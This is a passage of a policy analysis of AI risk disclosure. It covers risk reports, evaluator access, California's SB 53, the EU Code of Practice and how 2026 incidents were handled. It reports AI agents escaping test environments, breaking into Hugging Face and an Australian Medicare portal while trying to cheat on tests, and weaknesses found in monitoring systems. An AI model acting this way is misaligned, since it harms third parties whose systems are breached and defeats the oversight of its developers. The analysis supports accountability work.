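Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, argues that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. His proposed report would compile the evidence on how much catastrophic risk a company poses now and in the near future. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' views, and dangers the company lacks the evidence to rule out. He thinks it could even omit a verdict on the level of risk.

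Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to write safety cases that deal seriously with the risks that worry him most. He also thinks writing one puts researchers in the position of advocates. If the company would go ahead even if the argument failed, its staff will feel pressure to make the argument look good and will have less reason to search for bad news. Because informed people disagree widely about the danger, he thinks evidence would be more useful to them than the company's conclusion. He does not think a report on whether the company followed its own safety policy would be enough, because such policies are weak and vague.

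Anthropic's August report partly meets this standard. The misalignment chapter is close to a safety case, with numbered claims that lead to a reassuring conclusion. The reviewing model flagged excessive reassurance, which is the kind of problem Greenblatt predicts. The pages on the biological filters are much closer to what he wants.

The proposal assumes that readers can form their own estimate from a large amount of evidence. Greenblatt would have experts without conflicts of interest check the company's work, question its redactions and comment publicly on the risk. A family with no background in the subject would learn little from reading such a report, and even less if the report gave no verdict, so the family would depend on those experts to explain the evidence.

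Greenblatt considers the objection that developers can hide unfavourable evidence or fail to look for it. If a risk report then contains little evidence of danger, politicians may conclude that the company can proceed. With a safety case, the same lack of evidence would count against the company, because it could not show that its system was safe. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and he doubts that "the safety case was poor" would persuade anyone to act. He would let companies include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

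The missing filters are a useful test of this disagreement. In February Anthropic had not found the gap, so it could not have reported evidence about it. If the company had needed a safety case showing that the classifiers ran on every route to the models, somebody might have checked the feedback platforms. But the people listing the routes could have forgotten those platforms, as Anthropic did in February. The objection therefore has some force, but only if someone outside the company can test whether the list is complete.

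### Models that only the developer uses

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, but they may already have used the model internally for months. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures about this earlier use. It concentrates on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining the systems used to develop models. A misaligned model given such a task could sabotage safety research or insert weaknesses into code.

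The proposal has four parts. For capabilities, developers would give scores on a few public benchmarks after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. For usage, they would state how long models work without human direction and what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. They would also describe their safeguards and how they tested them. For governance, the details would include who has access to the models and which uses the company prohibits.

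Charnock and colleagues accept that some of this would help competitors, or help attackers and misaligned models evade the safeguards. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted third parties. This resembles the two-part solvency report for insurers, except that policyholders who distrust the five-page version can read the professionals' part, while the public could not read the detailed AI disclosures. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that a company may dislike revealing how little human oversight its models have, because this could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. The possibility of such scrutiny gives outsiders a reason to want the figure.

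Even a legislator may not get such information by asking for it. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. In a later letter to Dario Amodei, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and said Anthropic had not addressed this question or released the logs he had requested.

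The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures openness more broadly. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed the indicators and added companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were particularly secretive about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use. Affected publics need information about those effects most. A high score might not help them much, though, because a company can earn many of its points with facts about data and computing that only specialists can use.

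### Publishing what outside evaluators find

If the public cannot see the full evidence, it has to rely on what evaluators may publish after seeing it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose the terms of their work for METR. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The veto could still bias what readers see, because if a company blocked every unfavourable review, the published ones would all be favourable, however bad its reports were. Anthropic had the power to do this, although METR's critical review in May is evidence that it has not.

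The terms of access improved in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of outside evaluator.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lower (including SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit) | Narrow reviews | Only with Anthropic's permission |
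| Middle | More information | No approval needed |
| Highest (so far only METR) | Close to that of an employee | No approval needed; Anthropic may remove only narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture |

METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. For the November review of automated research, Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

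*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators working inside a developer publish detailed reports at least every quarter, with their evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. Otherwise, a developer could disclose nothing about an assessment, or only that it took place. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own plan for following the recommendations.

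Their case for access rests mainly on two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. So even evaluators working on site may not be able to check everything a developer tells the public.

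Publication can also be slow. METR's November review came out 16 weeks after the July date that the Risk Report applies to, and a hospital that needed to update its software could not have waited that long. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, and that particularly serious ones eventually reach a government body if other mechanisms fail. The hospital would then hear about the danger in time only if one of those bodies decided to warn it.

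## What California and European Union law tell the public

AI developers began publishing risk reports and system cards voluntarily, so they could leave out whatever they liked. Laws in California and the European Union have since narrowed that choice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Both laws define risk by the harm a model could do to society, whereas a prospectus covers what could harm an investment. But the two laws divide the information very differently between the public and the authorities.

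### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

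- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share value doesn't count towards the Act's $1 billion threshold, because the Act does not treat it as damage to property or loss of property. If a model escaped, hurt nobody and cut its developer's market value by $100 billion, shareholders would want to know, but none of that loss would count.

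The definition also excludes some harm to people with no stake in the company. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and seriously injures 40 people in one city and, months later, 40 in another. If these count as two incidents, neither reaches the threshold of more than 50 people. Or suppose criminals direct a model step by step through an attack that closes several hospitals, and 60 patients come to serious harm. That is enough people in one incident, but the attack may still not qualify, because humans supervised it and the model did what its user wanted. A lawyer might argue that a model tricked out of its safeguards had evaded its developer's control, but the wording fits a model acting on its own much better than one obeying a criminal.

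The Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models currently exceed that threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Act places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue of more than $500 million.

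### What residents can read and what the state keeps confidential

A large developer must publish two documents and send two kinds of report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. The office then compiles an overview of incidents.

| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework, on how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks | The public, on the developer's website | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days, with reasons |
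| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | The public, on the developer's website | No later than the model's release |
| Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Anonymised overview of incidents | Legislature and governor | Every year from 2027 |

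In the framework, the developer explains how it sets its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it responds to incidents. In the transparency report, it gives basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish this information in a system card instead, so there may be no document called a transparency report.

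Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell when something has been redacted. But the Act does not specify how detailed a summary must be, and a developer that leaves an awkward test result out of a short summary has not redacted anything. The omission could break the law only if it made the summary inadequate or misleading.

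The public learns much less about models that a developer uses only internally. Summaries of those risks are confidential, and even within the Office of Emergency Services only staff with a specific need may read them. Incident reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets residents request government documents. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a strong reason while attackers can still exploit a weakness, but it is weaker two years after the developer has fixed the problem, and the exemption has no end date.

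Many incidents never reach the office because a "critical safety incident" is narrowly defined. Two of the four categories require a death or bodily injury, caused by either unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or loss of control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must deceive its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So if an agent left its test environment and copied a clinic's patient records, the developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in this way.

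The yearly overview will give outsiders some idea of what the office has learned. The Act doesn't list it among the documents exempt from records requests, so residents will presumably be able to read it. But the information must be anonymised and aggregated. A total of six incidents could mean one at each of six companies or all six at a single company. A hospital choosing an AI supplier would want to know which, as would an injured person looking for someone to sue. An incident that the office reviewed just after one overview might also stay out of public view for almost a year.

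### What a resident can do with the published part

A patient who fears that an attack with an AI model will disable her hospital's computers won't find instructions for protecting herself in a framework about thresholds and internal governance. Her hospital's IT department may learn more from a transparency report, for example that a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. But the report isn't due until the model is released. If the department needs two weeks to test and install an update, attackers could have the model that whole time.

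SB 53 is more useful to her if she wants to complain. Large developers violate the Act if they don't follow their own frameworks. The American water customers in the earlier studies could point to a legal limit that their supplier had exceeded, and Californians can now do something similar with a developer's published commitments. A researcher who found that a company had released a model without a promised test could take the evidence to the state's attorney general or to a legislator. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers, unlike the water suppliers, set their own limits. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

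The developer must also publish a way for people to contact it, and the Office of Emergency Services must provide a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. These reports include the reasons the incident qualifies as critical and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. A patient is unlikely to know either, since the attack may look to her like any other computer failure. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

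Unlike the family behind the fireworks shed, she can't turn to her local council for stricter rules. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This leaves residents with the state and federal governments, where one person's complaint carries less weight. Uniform rules do make sense for a product that people use everywhere, and a town council would struggle to assess an AI model.

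### Who can enforce the duty to publish

A large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. Residents have no private right of action, so they cannot sue over a misleading or missing report. They keep their existing rights, so someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence and use the framework as evidence of the care the company had promised to take.

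The ceiling is low compared with what a large developer might gain from silence. Suppose an honest risk summary would cost the company $20 million in lost contracts, and the attorney general has a one in ten chance of discovering a misleading one. For a single violation, the expected penalty is at most

0.1 × $1 million = $100,000.

The maximum penalty would have to be $200 million to match the $20 million. The company might also fear several penalties, a scandal or a shareholder lawsuit, so the deterrent is stronger than this calculation implies. But most of the extra deterrence comes from outside SB 53.

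The attorney general also has to find out about the violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, "whistleblower tips" and the attorney general's own suspicions. The Act protects some whistleblowers. Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents may take evidence of a violation, or of a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or federal authorities. If the company retaliates, they can sue, and the court may award them attorney's fees. This private right belongs to people inside the company, who can see what it has left out of its reports, and outsiders benefit if one of those employees is willing to speak.

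### The report that EU developers give to the AI Office

The AI Act defines risk more broadly than SB 53. The safety chapter of the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) reproduces the Act's definition of "systemic risk". Such a risk arises specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, and a harm to rights could qualify even if nobody was injured. The Act's computing threshold is also lower, at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's.

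Companies do not have to sign the Code; they may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Those that sign must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, when they put a model on the EU market. In it, the company describes the model, documents how it identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office can also ask for detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safeguards.

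Measure 10.2 of the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports "If and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A model report's summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

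Whether a company must publish a summary under Measure 10.2 depends largely on the meaning of "necessary". Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use. Hospitals can fix the flaws only if they know they need to, so publication would help mitigate the risk, and a summary seems to be required. Now suppose the model could help someone engineer a disease. Most people could do nothing with that information, so publishing it would hardly mitigate the risk. Independent biologists might find mistakes in the company's risk assessment, which would be a reason to publish, but the company could reply that the AI Office already has the full report and can find the mistakes itself. Measure 10.2 does not specify whose assessment counts. The company decides first whether to publish, and it has an interest in the narrower reading.

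This condition has some merit because it ties publication to a purpose. Applied strictly, it could produce short summaries of just the dangers outsiders can act on. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can comply by publishing a long system card that no hospital has time to read. But Measure 10.2 treats publication purely as a tool for managing risk. People might want to know about a danger so that they can vote for a party that would ban it, and it is doubtful that this would make a summary "necessary".

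Signatories also need not publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. Readers who find no summary may therefore not know whether the model qualifies for this exception, the company thought publication unnecessary, or the company broke its commitment. In California, by contrast, a large developer that releases a frontier model without any risk summary is breaking the law, and anyone who visits its website can see that the summary is missing.

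Under the Code, developers report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The Code's list covers much more than California's critical safety incidents. If an agent stole a clinic's records and nobody was hurt, the theft could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have to report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The report must identify the victim or the affected group, but the Code's commitment on incidents does not require the developer to tell the victim, who may know about the theft but not that an AI model was involved.

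### Two defaults

Under SB 53, a developer releasing a new model publishes its report by default and must have a reason for each redaction, whereas under the Code it reports to the regulator by default and needs a reason to publish. This difference matters most when nobody is sure how useful a fact would be to outsiders. Suppose that in three of 20 tests, a model broke into an outdated type of hospital records system. A developer in California that wanted to redact this from a report containing its test results would have to argue that publication would endanger the public, for instance by showing attackers which systems to target. Under the Code, the AI Office would see the result in the full report, but a hospital would see it only if somebody had decided that publication was necessary.

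Reporting to a regulator can protect people who would never read a report. The family living behind the fireworks shed would probably rather have an inspector who can close it than a copy of the firm's safety manual. The European Commission has had such powers since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can request information, demand access to models and recall them. California's SB 53 gives the public more to read than EU law does, but it doesn't give the state's Office of Emergency Services the power to stop a model. The office can pass incident reports on to other authorities.

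But without information about the risks, the public cannot judge whether the regulator is doing its job. If the AI Office accepted a poor argument that a model was safe, outside researchers who had not seen the argument could not point out its flaws the way METR pointed out flaws in the survey in Anthropic's February report.

The EU's rules for insurers and chemical plants show that both regulators and the public can be readers. Under those rules, the reader's right does not depend on a finding that publication is necessary. The AI Act defines the risk by its effects on people exposed to frontier models, but under the Code those people have a weaker claim to information than a motorist has to her insurer's solvency ratio.

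Europeans can also read what SB 53 requires developers to publish on their websites, such as transparency reports. This does not help with models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, which exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

### SB 53's first year and the proposals to widen it

Supporters of SB 53 do not expect residents to be the main readers of the reports it requires. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) described the law's transparency measures as "evidence-generating". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the state the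 means to check their claims. On this view, residents who never read a transparency report still benefit if legislators use it to write a better law.

A year on, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step but say that California still needs stronger evaluation of models and enough information about serious incidents. They write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and accessing external databases without authorisation. Their support deserves some caution because several of them are close to the law or the industry. Singer co-wrote the 2025 California report that first set out the "trust but verify" approach, and other members of the writing group have since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and to Anthropic. These ties also give more weight to their admission that the state may be getting too little information.

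Support has also come from the free-market side. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against fixing one safety test in law, since the next model may make it useless. It is a weaker argument for keeping disclosure rules vague, because an outsider whose records an AI agent has copied needs to know what it took and when, even as models change.

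Other critics think the Legislature gave up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the law a compromise that came after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. That bill would have required outside safety audits and clarified developers' legal liability. Clearer liability would have mattered most to people without a contract, because they often need a court to make a company pay.

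The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outsiders' systems, showed how narrow the reporting duty is. Outsiders cannot tell whether developers reported these incidents under SB 53, because any such reports are confidential. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including extending reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations released on 18 November include safety standards set by the state, independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. If the Legislature adopts them, California will gain some of the regulatory strength that the EU already has. Even with wider reporting to the state, residents would still see only anonymised totals unless the Legislature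 also changed the confidentiality rules.

Other states have copied California's model with small changes for public readers. New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, requires the same broad types of document, so residents mainly gain a second state with a reason to check them. Illinois requires yearly audits by an independent third party, a duty that no other American jurisdiction imposes, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. The audits will give someone reading a developer's framework more reason to believe that the company follows it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. But the framework is the document that helps an exposed person least in an emergency, because it describes how a company intends to manage risks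 in general.

OpenAI proposed a change to SB 53 that better reflects the interests of outsiders. In August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". An incident would not have to cause a death or $1 billion in damage to qualify. The agent that copied a clinic's records would be covered even if it had never deceived its developer.

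The proposed definition still has gaps. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files would have bypassed its security but might not have compromised confidential information, even though the shutdown could be worse for patients than a leak. The passage Engadget quotes is also about monitoring, and in it OpenAI does not propose requiring developers to inform the third party. The clinic could therefore still have to discover the intrusion for itself, even if it was the reason for the new duty.

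## Outsiders reached by AI agents in 2026

The clinic whose records an AI agent copied was invented, but agents entered real outsiders' systems in 2026. From April, Anthropic's models reached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In May, a Google model entered the systems of three companies. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

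Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). That was at least 13 weeks after the earliest test, but it doesn't show how long the organisations waited to be told. Working that out for Anthropic's and Google's cases requires the dates when each developer noticed the intrusions and told the organisations. Company reports and government emails supply most of those dates for the two OpenAI incidents.

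### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill in what it believed was a closed environment. Its technical report dates their break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in, and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check their accounts for recent activity. Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an AI system but not which model it ran on. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the intruder only as an AI agent framework.

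OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to strange activity inside its own systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted the company again, and realised that both were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. It told Hugging Face quickly once it had made the connection, but the break-in had been over for a week by then, so the news helped Hugging Face understand the attack but came too late to prevent any of it.

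Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June, staff who investigated an alert advised that there was no need to stop the test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

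Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how it handled these signs. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the signs in May and June and the notice to Hugging Face on 20 July.

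### Eighty-three days to an email

The Australian agent was given the harmless task of researching medical spending. When the Medicare portal blocked its access to some information, it found a way in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. The table gives the Medicare dates in Australian time.

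| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents entered | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Developer knew | 20 July, with early signs from late May | By 12 August; exact day unknown |
| Developer told the affected party | 20 July | 10 September |
| Affected party first knew | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, when staff opened the email |
| Public knew | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 24 September, from the prime minister |
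| From first entry to the developer's notice | 9 days | 83 days |
| From the developer's knowledge to its notice | Same day | At least 29 days |
| From first entry to public disclosure | 5 days | 97 days |

The 97 days in the Medicare case have three parts. For up to 54 days, OpenAI had no record of the breach, which it found only when it reviewed old tests after the Hugging Face incident. For at least 29 more days, it knew about the breach but told nobody in the Australian government. The last 14 days passed between its email and the public announcement, and the government was responsible for much of that delay.

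OpenAI sent a useful email that identified the weakness, described what the agent had read, reported no evidence of access to personal information and offered a briefing. But the email went to an address where members of the public report security problems, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and the way OpenAI had given notice.

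Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also ordered investigators to find out why government systems had not detected the breach. The tabled messages show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach first. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Silence protects a system while attackers can still use the weakness, but this portal had been offline since 15 September. Officials still had logs to check, which may justify some of the wait. Even so, the first organisation to receive a notice may have its own reasons for not passing it on.

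### Account holders and patients

Hugging Face had security staff who could find an intruder and read a technical report. The Australian government did too, but the information had to get from a shared inbox to people with the authority to act. Other outsiders had no such staff, because somebody else held their accounts or records.

During the Hugging Face incident, the agents also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI promised to notify "service owners directly", so the account holders depend on those services to pass the message on. The technical report identifies one service only as "Organization 1", which may protect it from embarrassment but means its users cannot tell whether to check their accounts. Another agent copied part of a private dataset on Hugging Face into a public one. The private dataset's owner would need to know which rows the agent copied and whether strangers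 could still see them.

A reassuring statement about a service can also fail to address the person who was harmed. The agents took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". That was reassuring for Modal's other customers, but the customer whose application the agents controlled needed a different message.

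Medicare patients were lucky that the agent reached only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor", and no patient had to do anything. Had the agent copied personal records, patients might have waited months to find out. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, reports that Services Australia holds data on about 27.5 million people. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the auditors found that the agency had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them. The email notifying the agency about the agent took 83 days. If the agency had then taken another 50 days to report a breach, even the regulator would not have heard until day 133, and patients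 would not have known to watch for fraud during that time.

A contract with the developer did little for any of these people. OpenAI was already a Hugging Face customer, and their contract gave it a reason to get in touch on 17 July, but only to protect its own data. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with frontier models from commercial providers, which it does not name, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used an open-weight model instead, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only afterwards.

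A contract requiring the developer to report intrusions within, say, three days could have helped. But few organisations would think to negotiate such a clause with a company whose agents they never expect to encounter. In the Medicare case, OpenAI used an address open to anybody, so any dealings it had with the government did not provide a faster route.

### Whether earlier warnings would have been enough

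A developer might object, with some justification, that the public already had a warning. Risk reports exist to describe dangerous behaviour before it does harm, and nobody can list every future victim. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". The agents were trying to cheat on their test, and OpenAI points to a well-known example from a decade ago of an AI system gaming its score.

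Before the disclosures, developers had published less alarming risk assessments. In June, Anthropic rated the alignment risk "very low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although the earliest of its own incidents dated from April. The rating and the incidents are compatible, because a model can enter a company's computers without coming close to causing a catastrophe. But a small company that read "very low" would probably not have thought to check its server logs for Claude.

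Suppose OpenAI had given the clearest possible warning on 1 June by reporting that its agents sometimes left their test environments and could enter other organisations' systems. Hugging Face might then have watched its servers more closely, and Services Australia might have replaced its old portal sooner. Those would have been real benefits. But every organisation with a website would have received the same warning, and none would have known what day to expect an agent, which tokens to replace or which files the agent had read.

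Outsiders reached by AI agents need both periodic risk reports and direct notices. A periodic risk report describes a class of events, so that people can prepare and legislators can see a pattern. A notice to an affected party concerns one event and one recipient, and it becomes less useful with every day that an intruder may still have access.

The publishing schedule alone would make a periodic report a poor substitute for a notice. Anthropic's August report came out 30 days after the end of the period it covered. If a developer reports every six months and needs one month to publish, it discloses incidents one to seven months after they happen. If incidents are spread evenly over the period, the average delay is four months, longer than the Medicare breach stayed secret.

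OpenAI drew a similar distinction in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, writing that developers need standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". But sharing an incident publicly is different from telling the organisation it happened to. OpenAI's public announcement about Hugging Face would have been of little use to someone with an account on "Organization 1".

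### How sure a developer should be before it gives notice

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the Medicare delay to an Australian parliamentary committee. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had first wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". Kwon also accepted that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

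Waiting for facts isn't always unreasonable, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But the required degree of certainty is low. Suppose that checking a warning costs an organisation $5,000 and that an early warning saves it $200,000 if an agent really has entered its systems. The warning is worth sending if

*p* × $200,000 > $5,000,

that is, if the probability *p* of a real intrusion exceeds 2.5%. OpenAI was far past that point when it recorded the Medicare breach in August. A developer left to decide for itself will tend to wait longer than this, because it also counts the embarrassment and legal trouble that a notice may bring, which are no loss to the recipient.

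Early information can be wrong, so the recipient also needs corrections. On 24 September, Marles said the agents' contacts with three other Australian websites appeared to be "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five federal and state government sites.

OpenAI's promises about notice have become firmer since the summer. In its August response plan, it promised to clarify who would coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate" but set no deadline, though it gave its own staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts. In October, Kwon told the committee that the company would now notify relevant parties immediately and update them regularly (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids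 full public glare*, 2026). It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

Between those two dates, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing such incidents. According to press reports summarised in one of the tabled emails, it aims to publish an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Under the longer target, counted from 12 August, the Medicare breach would have been public by 28 August, almost four weeks before Albanese announced it. These targets are for informing the public, and an affected organisation should hear well before then so it can fix the weakness.

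Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had looked for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none. He said it would tell the authorities about any it did find "within a matter of days, or sooner". Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that developers in the EU have to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. A similar duty would have helped Australia in the Medicare case, because the government was itself the victim. But a private company in Hugging Face's position, or someone whose account an agent had used, would still have to wait for an official to pass on the warning.

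## Choosing the audience of an AI risk report

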